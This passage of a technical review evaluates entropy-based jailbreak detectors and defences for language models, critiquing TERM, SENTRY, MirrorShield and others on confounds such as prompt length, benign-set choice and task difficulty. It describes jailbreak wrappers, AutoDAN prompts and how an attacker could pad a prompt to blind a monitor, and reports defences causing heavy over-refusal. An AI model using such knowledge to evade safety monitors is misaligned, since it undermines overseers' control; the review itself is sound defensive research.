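The row without accumulation, where over-refusal jumped to 83%, is harder to explain. If that version simply uses each token's activation by itself, a rise still causes a full reversal but the reversal ends sooner, so the number of refusals should stay about the same or fall. Varying ρ between 0.3 and 0.7 had only small effects, so the jump probably reflects more than a shorter memory.

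The clearest evidence that TERM's outcomes depend on the intervention comes from varying the layer it changes while monitoring layer 12 with the same rule. Changing layer 12 blocked 99% of attacks from two families and caused 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. Changing layer 32 also blocked 99%, but over-refusal rose to 98.8%.

There is also a mechanistic reason to separate detection from blocking. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after instruction and safety training. Linear probes could already tell harmful from harmless prompts before that training, and did not systematically improve afterwards. In all 18 pairs, the MLPs, which process each token separately, contributed more to refusal after training, and this contribution became concentrated in the last quarter of the network. A defence can therefore produce many more refusals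 by acting on the later stage, without recognising harm any better.

### The signal without the intervention

Dang and colleagues also recorded the signals without changing the models' answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B the 650 jailbreak prompts and the 550 questions from XSTest and OKTest, and had each model write answers of up to 32 tokens. They set each threshold on one part of the data, aiming to flag at most 5% of benign answers, and tested it on the rest. They counted every flagged jailbreak prompt as a detected attack, whether or not the model complied.

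TERM's accumulated score, which had caught almost nothing in its original direction, became the best of the signals once the training data determined the direction. These are average detection rates over the three models and seven attack families:

| Signal | Before the first token | By step 4 | By step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated score, direction learned | 41.8% | 64.9% | 77.3% |
| Raw attention entropy, direction learned | 36.0% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
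| Predictive entropy, direction learned | 4.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% |
| Size of deviation from the baseline, ignoring sign | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

The corrected score flagged 4.4% of the benign answers, and raw attention entropy flagged 5.1%. Together, baseline, scaling and accumulation made detection faster but raised the detection rate by only two percentage points by the end.

The reversal of direction is hard to reconcile with the usual account of how TERM works. It implies that jailbreak prompts mostly scored lower than the benign questions, so a rule that acts on high scores should intervene more on the benign ones. The two experiments differ in some ways, since the signal test used layer 14 on Llama and no margin, and in the defence every intervention also changes the text that follows. Still, TERM's success may depend less on detecting attacks than its results suggest. Perhaps a few reversed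 updates are enough to make the model refuse a jailbreak, which it was already inclined to refuse, but too few to stop it answering a harmless question. Reversing the update equally often but at random tokens would test this, and none of the four ablations does so.

The early detections also provide little evidence about compliance. Before the model generates its first token, both averages come from the prompt, and the score compares the prompt's last 8 tokens with its last 16. The corrected score flagged more than half of the attacks it ever caught at this point. Many of the attacks also wrap the request in a persona or a story, or encode it, while the benign examples printed in the paper are plain questions of about a sentence. Some of the separation could come from format and length, as it can whenever attacks and benign prompts come from different collections.

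### Maths problems and ordinary instructions

Dang and colleagues tested, layer by layer, whether raw attention entropy can separate plainly harmful requests from benign ones when the harmful requests have no jailbreak wrapping. They used ten models and three collections of harmful requests, AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They compared each collection with GSM8K and then with ordinary harmless instructions.

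AUROC against the maths problems was near 1.0 in many Llama and Qwen layers but more erratic in Gemma. AUROC against the harmless instructions was near 0.5 for HarmBench requests in many Llama and Qwen layers, and below 0.5 for JailbreakBench requests in much of Qwen3-14B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the separation between AdvBench requests and harmless instructions declined through the middle layers and recovered later.

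Only the benign set changed between the two comparisons. Entropy evidently separates prose instructions from maths word problems very well, and that accounts for most of the near-perfect scores. Dang and colleagues nevertheless used the comparison with GSM8K to identify promising layers for TERM. This may matter less for the defence than for a detector, since TERM starts from raw entropy but uses changes from the prompt's baseline. But the analysis gives no reason to expect that the chosen layer responds to harm.

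They write that absolute attention entropy is unreliable because harmless prompts can spread attention widely, while malicious prompts that use short templates or encoded instructions can concentrate it. They also say repeatedly that the accumulated score controls the intervention and is not a label of harm, since harmless answers can produce sustained rises too.

### Why harmful cases can have higher or lower entropy

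TERM triggers when attention entropy rises from the prompt to the answer, while Chen and colleagues found lower entropy in harmful answers than in harmless ones. Both can be right if, for example, entropy rises from 0.40 in a jailbreak prompt to 0.46 in its answer but stays at 0.60 from a harmless prompt to its answer. Only the jailbreak shows a rise, yet its answer still has the lower entropy.

The measurements also differ in how they account for length. Chen and colleagues did not normalise for it, while TERM does and also limits how far back it goes. Li and colleagues found that part of the pattern they saw in raw entropy weakened when they kept only the first 512 tokens of each response, so position and context length can contribute to such differences.

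A more basic problem is that a jailbreak can redirect attention without making it more diffuse. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how much attention four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gave to the harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt. They divided this by the attention the request got on its own. As they optimised GCG strings on Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to 0.3, and it fell similarly under two other kinds of attack.

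The effect on entropy depends on where the attention goes. If a head puts 60% of its weight on one word of the request and 40% on another token, its entropy is 0.67. The entropy stays the same if the 60% moves to a single word in the jailbreak text, but rises to 2.89 if the 60% spreads evenly over 40 tokens of an appended string. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes the changes in its averaged attention maps as targeted rerouting rather than global disruption, which suggests that a layer's average entropy could rise, fall or barely change.

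Hu and colleagues have the best evidence that diffuse attention can be dangerous, because they changed the model's attention directly. Their defence sharpens attention to the prompt, which made attacks succeed less often. They suggest that the sharper attention may settle on the harmful request and trigger a refusal, or may settle on the surrounding text, so that the model loses track of the request. The defence may therefore reduce harm even when attention doesn't return to the harmful request.

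In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a background process. On Qwen2.5-7B, these questions had higher attention entropy, measured from the last token of the prompt, than both ordinary safe prompts and truly unsafe ones. The gap was largest for verbs and for words other than nouns. Wang and colleagues did not adjust for the number of words in each group, so length may contribute, but a monitor that treats high entropy as a sign of danger would probably flag many of these questions.

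This could explain why the direction reversed in TERM's signal test, where every benign prompt came from XSTest or OKTest. If those prompts have unusually high entropy, attacks will look low by comparison, though the same attacks could look high against a different benign set. Harmful compliance most likely does not raise or lower entropy consistently, and the direction depends on the model, the layer and, above all, the comparison group.

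In *MirrorShield*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a direction by ignoring the sign of the entropy difference. They generate harmless "mirror" prompts with about the same length and grammar as the user's prompt, then divide the absolute entropy difference between two mirrors by the absolute difference between the prompt and a mirror. The ratio should be near 1 for a harmless prompt, and they found it well below 1 for several kinds of jailbreak. Matching the form of the prompt is a much better control than comparing requests with maths problems. However, the method needs an extra model to write the mirrors, another to select them and additional passes through the main model, so it is no longer lightweight. Ignoring the sign worked very badly in TERM's signal test, but that test used the prompt itself as the reference.

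### A baseline that the attacker writes

Calibrating against the prompt removes differences in style or language that affect the prompt and the answer equally. Dang and colleagues show algebraically that if entropy is the sum of a constant for the prompt and a part that varies by token, subtracting the baseline cancels the constant. But the user writes the prompt, so an attacker who knows about TERM could try to end the request with text that spreads attention widely, making the baseline so high that the answer never rises above it. Chat software adds fixed tokens after the user's message, which would limit this attack if the baseline covers only a few tokens.

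Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, take their baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the provider puts before every conversation and the user cannot change. Their method otherwise resembles TERM, except that it tracks predictive entropy while the model reads the prompt, adds up deviations from the baseline until they cross a threshold, and does not intervene in the model's behaviour. Its AUROC of 0.88 for prompts with optimised suffixes on Llama 2 7B therefore measures detection. TERM has no comparable figure, and Dang and colleagues left attacks designed to evade it for future work.

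## Predictive entropy in prompts and answers

Predictive entropy comes from next-token probabilities, so a monitor can compute it without recovering attention weights. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) studies how this entropy changes from token to token while a model reads a prompt. The best statistic separated harmful requests from ordinary harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.941 on two of three models. On those two models, the AUROC fell to about 0.35 when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

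### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens is a technique that applies the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W h),

where h is the hidden state at some layer and position, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. It can be inaccurate, because training fits the matrix to the hidden states of the last layer and not to earlier ones.

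Nikolenko and colleagues computed the entropy of this prediction at each position in the prompt for eight evenly spaced layers, all in a single pass. This gives a sequence of entropies for each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unembedding matrix has about 525 million entries, so applying it to one middle layer at every token adds roughly 7% to the computation for a prompt.

### Averages and trends

Some of the statistics they computed from each sequence ignore the order of the entropies. These static features include the mean, the maximum and the standard deviation. Trend features depend on the order:

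- Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions. It is the number of pairs in which entropy is higher at the later position, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the number of all pairs.
- Spearman's ρ is the correlation between a token's position and the rank of its entropy.
- Monotonicity is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in a chosen direction.

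Both τ and ρ range from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. The two invented sequences below contain the same five entropies in a different order, so only the trend features differ:

| Entropies | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation | τ | ρ | Share of steps down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.41 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2, 5, 1, 4, 3 | 3 | 5 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

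In the first sequence, entropy is lower at the later position in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so τ is (1 − 9)/10.

The direction of entropy change that indicates harm differs between models. Entropy fell more consistently over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rose more consistently in Gemma. The team estimated the direction for each model on held-out data and then kept it fixed, so a provider would need labelled harmful prompts for each new model.

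### Results against ordinary prompts

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Nikolenko and colleagues call them jailbreaks, but these are mainly collections of harmful requests, and the study did not add jailbreak wrapping. The harmless prompts came from UltraChat, which consists mostly of routine requests to an assistant, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak. These are the AUROCs for UltraChat against AdvBench, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model:

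| Feature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.796 | 0.838 | 0.813 |
| Monotonicity | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |

Monotonicity averaged 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma across all six pairs of harmful and harmless datasets. It scored 0.999 on Llama and 1.000 on Qwen when separating AdvBench from WildJailbreak, the harmless set in that pair.

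The team concludes that the useful signal lies in trends rather than averages, and in middle layers rather than the last one. The appendix results make both conclusions less clear. Mean entropy at the last layer examined reached 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen. At the 69% layer, the standard deviation scored 0.939 on Qwen, about the same as monotonicity, and the maximum scored 0.842 on Gemma, beating all three trend features there. These appendix figures may be somewhat too high, because they stay above 0.5 even for features with hardly any signal, so the team probably took the better of the two directions for each feature.

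Monotonicity on Llama scored 0.931 at a layer only 12% of the way through the model. The maximum entropy scored 0.930 at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine information from different tokens. A high score at that depth more likely reflects a difference in vocabulary or length than recognition of harm.

### Hard negatives

Nikolenko and colleagues ran a harder test with the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in topic and wording. Examples include a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. Average monotonicity AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. Kendall's τ, which they had found more consistent across models, fell to 0.351, 0.417 and 0.320.

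An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless prompts tended to get more "harmful" scores than harmful prompts did. On Llama, the harmless prompt had the more "harmful" score in about 65% of random pairs on average, and in 91% of pairs with StrongREJECT prompts (AUROC 0.090). Reversing the direction of the score would improve this result but worsen the earlier ones, turning an AUROC of 0.941 into 0.059.

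The team thinks the signal follows the structure of a prompt, not whether its meaning is harmful. They describe it as a score relative to a chosen set of benign prompts. Dang and colleagues found a similar dependence on the benign set for attention entropy.

The appendix attributes the collapse to overlap in topic and phrasing. Some of the harmless labels are debatable, such as the one on a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials. But overlap alone would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, whereas a value of 0.090 requires a strong and consistent difference between the two sets.

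### Prompt length as a possible explanation

That difference could be due to length. The main text defines monotonicity as a share of steps, but the appendix describes it as upward changes in entropy relative to total variation, the sum of all absolute changes. The experiments seem to have used the appendix's definition. For the login-credentials prompt, τ is −0.673, or −37/55, which fits a sequence of 11 entropies and so ten steps, but the prompt's monotonicity is 0.297, which cannot be a share of ten steps.

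Let U be the sum of the upward changes and D the sum of the downward ones. U − D is then the last entropy minus the first, and the appendix's definition becomes

U/(U + D) = ½ + (last − first)/(2(U + D)).

Every additional token adds to U + D, but the difference between the last entropy and the first need not keep growing. The score therefore tends towards 0.5 in longer prompts. Suppose entropy falls by 6 between the first and last positions and moves up or down by an average of 2 per step. The score is then 0.35 for a prompt with 10 steps, 0.45 for one with 30 and 0.485 for one with 100. On Llama and Qwen, where falling entropy counts as harmful, the shortest prompt would look the most harmful regardless of its content.

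This would explain the whole pattern if AdvBench requests are mostly shorter than those in UltraChat and WildJailbreak, and if JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are shorter than StrongREJECT's requests. Nikolenko and colleagues do not report the lengths, but they list length, topic, perplexity and hidden-state probes among the baselines that future work should compare with their method. Length may not fully explain the pattern, since τ does not have the same built-in bias and also fell below chance. Still, a monitor that counts tokens would need almost no computation, and it is not yet known whether monotonicity does better.

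Two of the three models also had no safety training. The model identifiers in the paper belong to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, which have only learned to predict text. Qwen3-8B had further training to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The trends in the two base models therefore cannot come from a conflict between a request and a learned tendency to refuse. The team acknowledges that deployed models, which have had safety training, may behave differently.

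The study measured entropy only while the models processed prompts. It did not generate answers or check whether a model would comply, so its results concern harmful requests, not harmful compliance.

### Entropy in the answer

*Safety Instincts* tested four instruction-tuned models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and found higher predictive entropy in harmful answers than in refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy was 1.161 for harmful answers and 0.477 for safe refusals. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 if both groups were normally distributed with equal variance.

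Refusals use a few stock phrases, so the next word is easy to predict. Comparing refusals with harmful answers leaves out most of the answers that a provider's model gives, which are neither.

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, included harmless answers in the test of their detector, SENTRY. It uses only the first ten tokens of an answer and computes

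score = Σ wᵢ(−ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote and wᵢ is the token's importance. SENTRY estimates importance by removing the token and measuring how much the meaning of the sentence changes, and it scales the weights to add up to 1. Although the paper calls this predictive entropy, the formula scores the chosen token, as perplexity does. With equal weights, the score would be the logarithm of the ten tokens' perplexity.

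The main test used 50 harmless prompts written by DeepSeek-V3, 50 plainly harmful prompts, and 50 harmful prompts with a jailbreak wrapper. To label successful attacks rather than mere attempts, the test checked the start of each answer for seven phrases, such as "I cannot". An attack counted as successful if none appeared, so a useless answer could also count. On Llama 3 8B, after excluding the top and bottom quarters of scores, the average was 0.15 for harmless prompts, 0.12 for plainly harmful prompts (which the model refused), and 0.44 for jailbreaks.

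Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at the 75th percentile of the harmless prompts, so SENTRY flags about a quarter of those prompts. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Model | Precision | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.70 | 0.33 |

These precisions apply to a test in which up to a third of the prompts were successful attacks. On Llama 3 8B, catching all 50 attacks with a precision of 0.72 means about 19 false alarms among the other 100 prompts.

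They also tested 600 prompts based on XSTest, whose safe questions sound dangerous. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY had an F1 score (which combines precision and the true-positive rate) of 0.81 for attacks. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained to classify harmful content, scored 0.54. However, it was given only ten tokens of each answer, and they note that it needs more text to work well.

The threshold may not carry over to other harmless prompts. When the team scored 2,000 harmless prompts from a different dataset on Llama 3 8B, the middle half of the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.34 and averaged 0.24. The original threshold of 0.21 would probably have flagged more than half of these prompts. The team still considers samples of 50 prompts fairly generalisable.

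The jailbreak wrapper is a bigger problem for the interpretation. All attacks on a given model used the same wrapper, which for most models combined an unrestricted persona, colour codes scattered between the words, an instruction to communicate in a cipher, and a ban on words common in refusals. The first ten tokens of an answer to such a prompt could be hard to predict even if the underlying request were harmless. The experiment did not test harmless requests in the same wrapper, so it cannot separate the effect of complying from the effect of the strange instructions.

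Vicuna's jailbreak answers scored slightly lower than its harmless ones (0.16 against 0.19), contrary to the expected pattern. Rubenbauer and colleagues suggest that high scores arise when an attack makes a model act against its safety training, and that Vicuna has too little safety training for this to happen. If so, the detector would fail on models with little safety training, where it is most needed.

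### The first token

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use only the first token of the answer. They flag a prompt when the model's confidence, defined as the probability of the most likely token, is low. Their test compares jailbreak prompts with benign prompts from collections of chat conversations, reasoning problems and language-understanding tasks. The AUROC therefore measures how well confidence detects jailbreak attempts, whether or not the model complies.

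Confidence alone was unreliable, so they added two steps. One divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before computing the probabilities. This can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. The other puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the user's prompt. The table gives AUROCs against AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm:

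| Version | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.874 | 0.162 | 0.659 |
| With temperature | 0.887 | 0.171 | 0.708 |
| With instruction | 0.944 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| With both | 0.958 | 0.796 | 0.895 |

On Vicuna 7B, the attacks made the model more confident than the benign prompts did, and on Vicuna 13B the AUROC was only 0.047 even with the temperature adjusted. The AutoDAN prompt printed in the paper may explain this, because it tells the model to begin with "Sure, here is how to", which leaves little doubt about the first word. A harmless request for an answer in a fixed format could have the same effect.

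The added instruction made the largest difference, but it changes the input for every user, so the method no longer just measures what the model would compute anyway. The instruction adds almost no time (396 seconds instead of 394 for the benign prompts). With it, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, more than doubled from 9.4% to 19.6%. The method also needs labelled attacks to choose the temperature, and its AUROC on Vicuna 7B dropped to 0.476 against an attack designed with full knowledge of the method.

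Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, likewise found that the first token of an answer had higher entropy under attack. Benign prompts usually left one or two likely candidates for that token, while attacks left more. The researchers trained a classifier on the 50 highest next-token probabilities at each of the first five positions (250 numbers in all) rather than relying on entropy alone. A trained classifier can learn a different pattern for each attack, so it doesn't have to assume, as a fixed rule does, that all attacks shift entropy in the same direction.

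The dataset includes only attacks that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified as successful. Its benign prompts come from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and QNLI, a question-answering dataset. Successful attacks are more relevant positive examples than mere attempts. But because the data contains no failed attacks, the classifier trained on it could score well by recognising the attack's format, without learning anything about compliance.

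### Successful and failed attacks

Comparing successful with failed jailbreaks addresses that problem, because both groups consist of attacks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 720 attempts, applying three attacks to each of 60 harmful requests on four models. Llama Guard judged success. The paper's statistic is a difference between logits rather than an entropy. At each token, it averages the ten highest logits from a list of compliance words and subtracts the same average for a list of refusal words.

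The average over the first five tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.771. The time at which refusal words first became dominant did slightly better, at 0.784, and a logistic regression trained on 13 features of the same sequence reached 0.826. Some of this separation may reflect differences between models and attacks rather than between individual attempts, since the success rate ranged from 5% to 80% across the twelve combinations of model and attack. The team also warns that raw values are not comparable between models.

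These figures are lower than many of those for distinguishing jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, but they come closer to measuring compliance. However, the statistic detects early signs of refusal, which are absent from ordinary harmless answers as well as from harmful compliance. Park and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that uses the statistic to stop answers early. The rule reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1% and raised no false alarms on plain harmless questions. It had no effect in any of the four models on attacks that built up context over several turns.

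## Entropy and the difficulty of harmless problems

On harmless maths, science and image problems, attention entropy and predictive entropy both tend to be higher when the model finds the problem harder. A model has to be able to do a task before it can give harmful help with it, so a statistic that tracks success at the task could differ between safe and unsafe answers even if harm has no effect on the statistic.

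### Harder problems and more diffuse attention

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The problems covered grade-school maths, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and they measured difficulty by how many models solved each one. For six of the models, they also computed attention entropy over the question's tokens, averaged over heads and layers, on 200 problems per model.

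The correlation between a problem's entropy and the number of models that solved it was between −0.41 and −0.48, so harder problems tended to have more diffuse attention. Entropy accounts for 17% to 23% of the variance in difficulty. If both quantities were normally distributed, the harder of two random problems would have the higher entropy about 65% of the time.

Usama and Chang suggest that attention heads focus on specific parts of a problem the model can solve, but spread attention over the whole input when it cannot solve the problem. They describe their evidence as correlational. The evidence pools four benchmarks with different formats, and the entropy formula does not adjust for length. If one benchmark had longer questions and fewer correct answers than the others, that alone could produce a correlation between entropy and correctness.

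Shang and colleagues controlled for this in their arithmetic experiment. They used a single type of problem at four levels of difficulty, in one format and with matched input lengths, because they considered attention entropy too sensitive to structure and content to mix different types. These are the averages for Mistral 7B:

| Difficulty level | Answering directly | With reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
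| 1 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 3 | 5.04 | 4.94 |
| 4 | 6.10 | 5.92 |

Entropy rose at every level. Reasoning steps lowered it slightly on the harder problems, although they lengthen the text and so raise the maximum possible entropy. This is better evidence that difficulty itself makes attention more diffuse, but it comes from one small model and one type of problem.

The pattern also appears with images. Cho and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B mark the part of an image that a text refers to, and counted a sample as difficult if the marked region overlapped poorly with the correct one. In the three layers Cho and colleagues examined, difficult samples had higher attention entropy. Entropy also predicted how much step-by-step reasoning would help, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Adjusting for target size only reduced this to 0.57, so small, hard-to-see objects do not explain the correlation.

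A monitor would tend to flag hard homework problems if it used diffuse attention as a warning sign, and easy questions if it used concentrated attention.

### Sparser hidden states

Hidden states also change as problems get harder, but they become more concentrated. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied the last-layer hidden state at the prompt's last token. Its main statistic squares every number in the hidden state and takes the share of the total that comes from the largest 10%. A higher share means a sparser hidden state. For example, the share would be 36/45, or 0.8, for a hidden state consisting of one 6 and nine 1s, and 0.1 for one with ten equal numbers.

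Jin and colleagues found that hidden states in Qwen and Llama models became sparser with harder maths problems, more answer options, longer contexts, and statements that contradicted what the model had learned. The effect appeared in models of up to about 70 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small models.

They also write that the effect is noisy for individual examples and becomes clear only in averages over a dataset. On MATH-500, a benchmark with five difficulty levels, the absolute correlation between sparsity and difficulty was above 0.89, presumably because it compares the averages of the levels. On 10,000 problems from another maths dataset, every p-value was below 10⁻¹¹⁷. With that many problems, a correlation of only 0.23, which explains about 5% of the variance, would produce such a p-value. For a runtime monitor, the strength of the relationship matters much more than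 the p-value.

Some of the effect may also come from prompt length. Jin and colleagues made multiple-choice questions harder by increasing the number of options from 10 to 15 and then 20. This lengthens the prompt without changing the question, and longer contexts had sparser hidden states in their experiments.

In another test, they asked Qwen2.5-1.5B about the colour of a mango's flesh after different opening texts. The largest 5% of the numbers made up 57% of the total after a true sentence about bananas, 60% after a false one, and 76% after a single unrelated word, such as "Promotion". The stray word hardly makes the question harder, yet it raised the share much more than the false sentence did.

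Jin and colleagues attribute sparsity to unfamiliarity. They trained small transformers on an artificial set of facts and rules and tracked the hidden states throughout. In the largest model, the share carried by the top 5% rose from about 27.5% to 31.8% while the model learned the basic structure, then fell to 27.8% as it mastered the data. At one checkpoint, the share was 29.6% for memorised facts and 30.1% for rule combinations outside the training data. The smaller models showed no clear pattern. An input can be unfamiliar without being difficult, so unfamiliarity is a separate possible explanation for what a monitor detects.

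### A probe trained to predict difficulty

If difficulty affects activations, a probe should be able to predict it. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state to human difficulty ratings of maths problems. They compared this probe with predictive entropy at the first token of the answer. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings:

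| Model | Probe | Entropy | Probe, adjusted for entropy, length and topic | Entropy, adjusted for probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.29 | −0.08 |

The probe did much better than entropy on all three models, and on two of them entropy added almost nothing to the probe's prediction. Lee and colleagues conclude that the probe captures more than uncertainty about the next token.

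On Qwen, adjusting for entropy, prompt length and topic reduced the probe's correlation from 0.85 to 0.10. Some topics are harder than others, so the probe may partly recognise the topic. When Lee and colleagues applied it to MATH-500 without retraining, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.47.

During the solution of one very hard problem, entropy and the probe's difficulty score sometimes moved together and sometimes in opposite directions. Entropy was mostly near zero on digits, where the probe's score was higher. A wrong digit can ruin a solution even if the model gave it a probability close to 1.

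Averaging entropy across tokens can also hide difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that next-token entropy tends to fall as context builds up, so a surprising condition near the end of a problem can make the problem much harder and still have lower entropy than the opening words. Supplementing the mean with features such as the slope and total variation of the entropy sequence improved difficulty predictions on problems like those used in training.

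### Estimating answer quality from entropy

The best case for entropy as a practical monitor comes from work on answer quality. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates how well a model performs on a whole category of requests. It computes predictive entropy at each token of an answer from the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens, which many commercial APIs provide. It summarises these entropies in up to 17 numbers, including the mean, maximum and quantiles, and trains a small model to predict the answer's quality from them. The estimate for a category is the average prediction over its answers.

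The first test used ten maths and science benchmarks and nine models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. An estimator trained on answers to one easy and one very hard benchmark was used to estimate accuracy on the other eight. The correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90 for eight of the nine models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimates were off by only three percentage points on average.

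The second test used 1,300 turns from real user conversations in 11 categories, which is closer to a provider's traffic. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the method estimated each category's average score after training on the other ten. The correlation between estimated and actual averages was 0.91 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.84 and 0.79 for two Gemma 3 models. For the other five models it ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero.

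Answer length does not explain the four good results. Length alone had a correlation of only 0.13 for Phi-3.5-mini, and adding it to the entropy features barely changed the estimates for any of the four. However, the judging model's scores may be biased, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro do not know why the method works for some models but not others.

The method's results are much stronger for categories than for single answers. On the maths and science benchmarks, its ability to separate correct from incorrect answers was almost unrelated to how closely it estimated a benchmark's overall accuracy. Some estimates were accurate even when the method was close to chance on individual answers.

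Averaging explains the difference, as it did for the heatmaps of attention entropy. If the average scores of two categories differ by 0.2 standard deviations, comparing one random answer from each ranks the categories correctly only 56% of the time, but comparing the averages of 100 answers from each does so 92% of the time. A provider could use such averages to find where its model performs badly, but not to decide which answer to stop.

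Entropy's link with quality could also affect the jailbreak results. Attacks often disguise a request with a cipher, a translation or a nested story, which also makes the task harder. Some of the raised predictive entropy in jailbroken answers may come from this extra difficulty.

The link can change direction, though. Most of the statistics that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested were lower for correct answers. In *ARES* (2025), which studies reasoning in image-and-text models, correct answers to easy problems likewise had fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones. On hard problems, correct answers had more high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones and were usually longer, because success required more exploration.

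### How task success could separate safe from unsafe answers

Suppose that attention entropy depends only on whether the model solved the task, and is 3.0 if it did and 3.5 if it did not. Suppose also that the model solved the task in 90% of its unsafe answers but only 30% of its safe ones. The last row of this invented example adds ordinary harmless requests, 90% of which the model solves:

| Answers | Solved (entropy 3.0) | Not solved (entropy 3.5) | Mean entropy |
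|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90% | 10% | 3.05 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 30% | 70% | 3.35 |
| Answers to ordinary requests | 90% | 10% | 3.05 |

Unsafe answers have lower mean entropy than safe ones, although harm itself has no effect on entropy. The gap of 0.30 is the effect of solving the task (0.5) multiplied by the difference between the two groups in the share of tasks solved (0.6).

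The example would also give a respectable AUROC of 0.80. If unsafe and safe answers are paired at random, the unsafe answer has lower entropy in 63% of pairs, and the two are equal in another 34%, which count as half. A monitor that flags entropies of 3.0 would catch 90% of the unsafe answers, but it would also flag 90% of the answers to ordinary requests.

We can only infer how far this explains the lower entropy of unsafe answers to multi-image requests, because Chen and colleagues did not compare entropy between solved and unsolved puzzles. The direction of the difference fits, since attention was more concentrated in unsafe answers, as it is in answers to easier problems. In the most common kind of harmful answer they found by manual review, the model appeared to put solving the puzzle ahead of safety. The explanation could also account for why single images showed no clear pattern. If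 a single picture needs little interpretation, the model would understand almost every request, and the share solved would hardly differ between safe and unsafe answers.

The many evasive answers remain a problem for this explanation. If only the misunderstandings (8% to 23% of safe answers) counted as unsolved, the gap in the example would be 0.04 to 0.12, even if every unsafe answer counted as solved. The gap would be larger only if many evasions also counted as unsolved, which is possible if the model recognised the harm without working out what the images show.

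The difficulty of a request could also counteract the effect of solving it. Chen and colleagues write that request types needing more abstract, multi-step reasoning tended to draw more harmful answers. If those requests also made attention more diffuse, as harder arithmetic does, unsafe answers should have had higher entropy on average. The effect of solving the puzzle would have to outweigh this increase. Task success probably contributes to the multi-image gap, but the published figures are compatible with it explaining anywhere from a small share to nearly all of the gap.

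### Separating harm from difficulty

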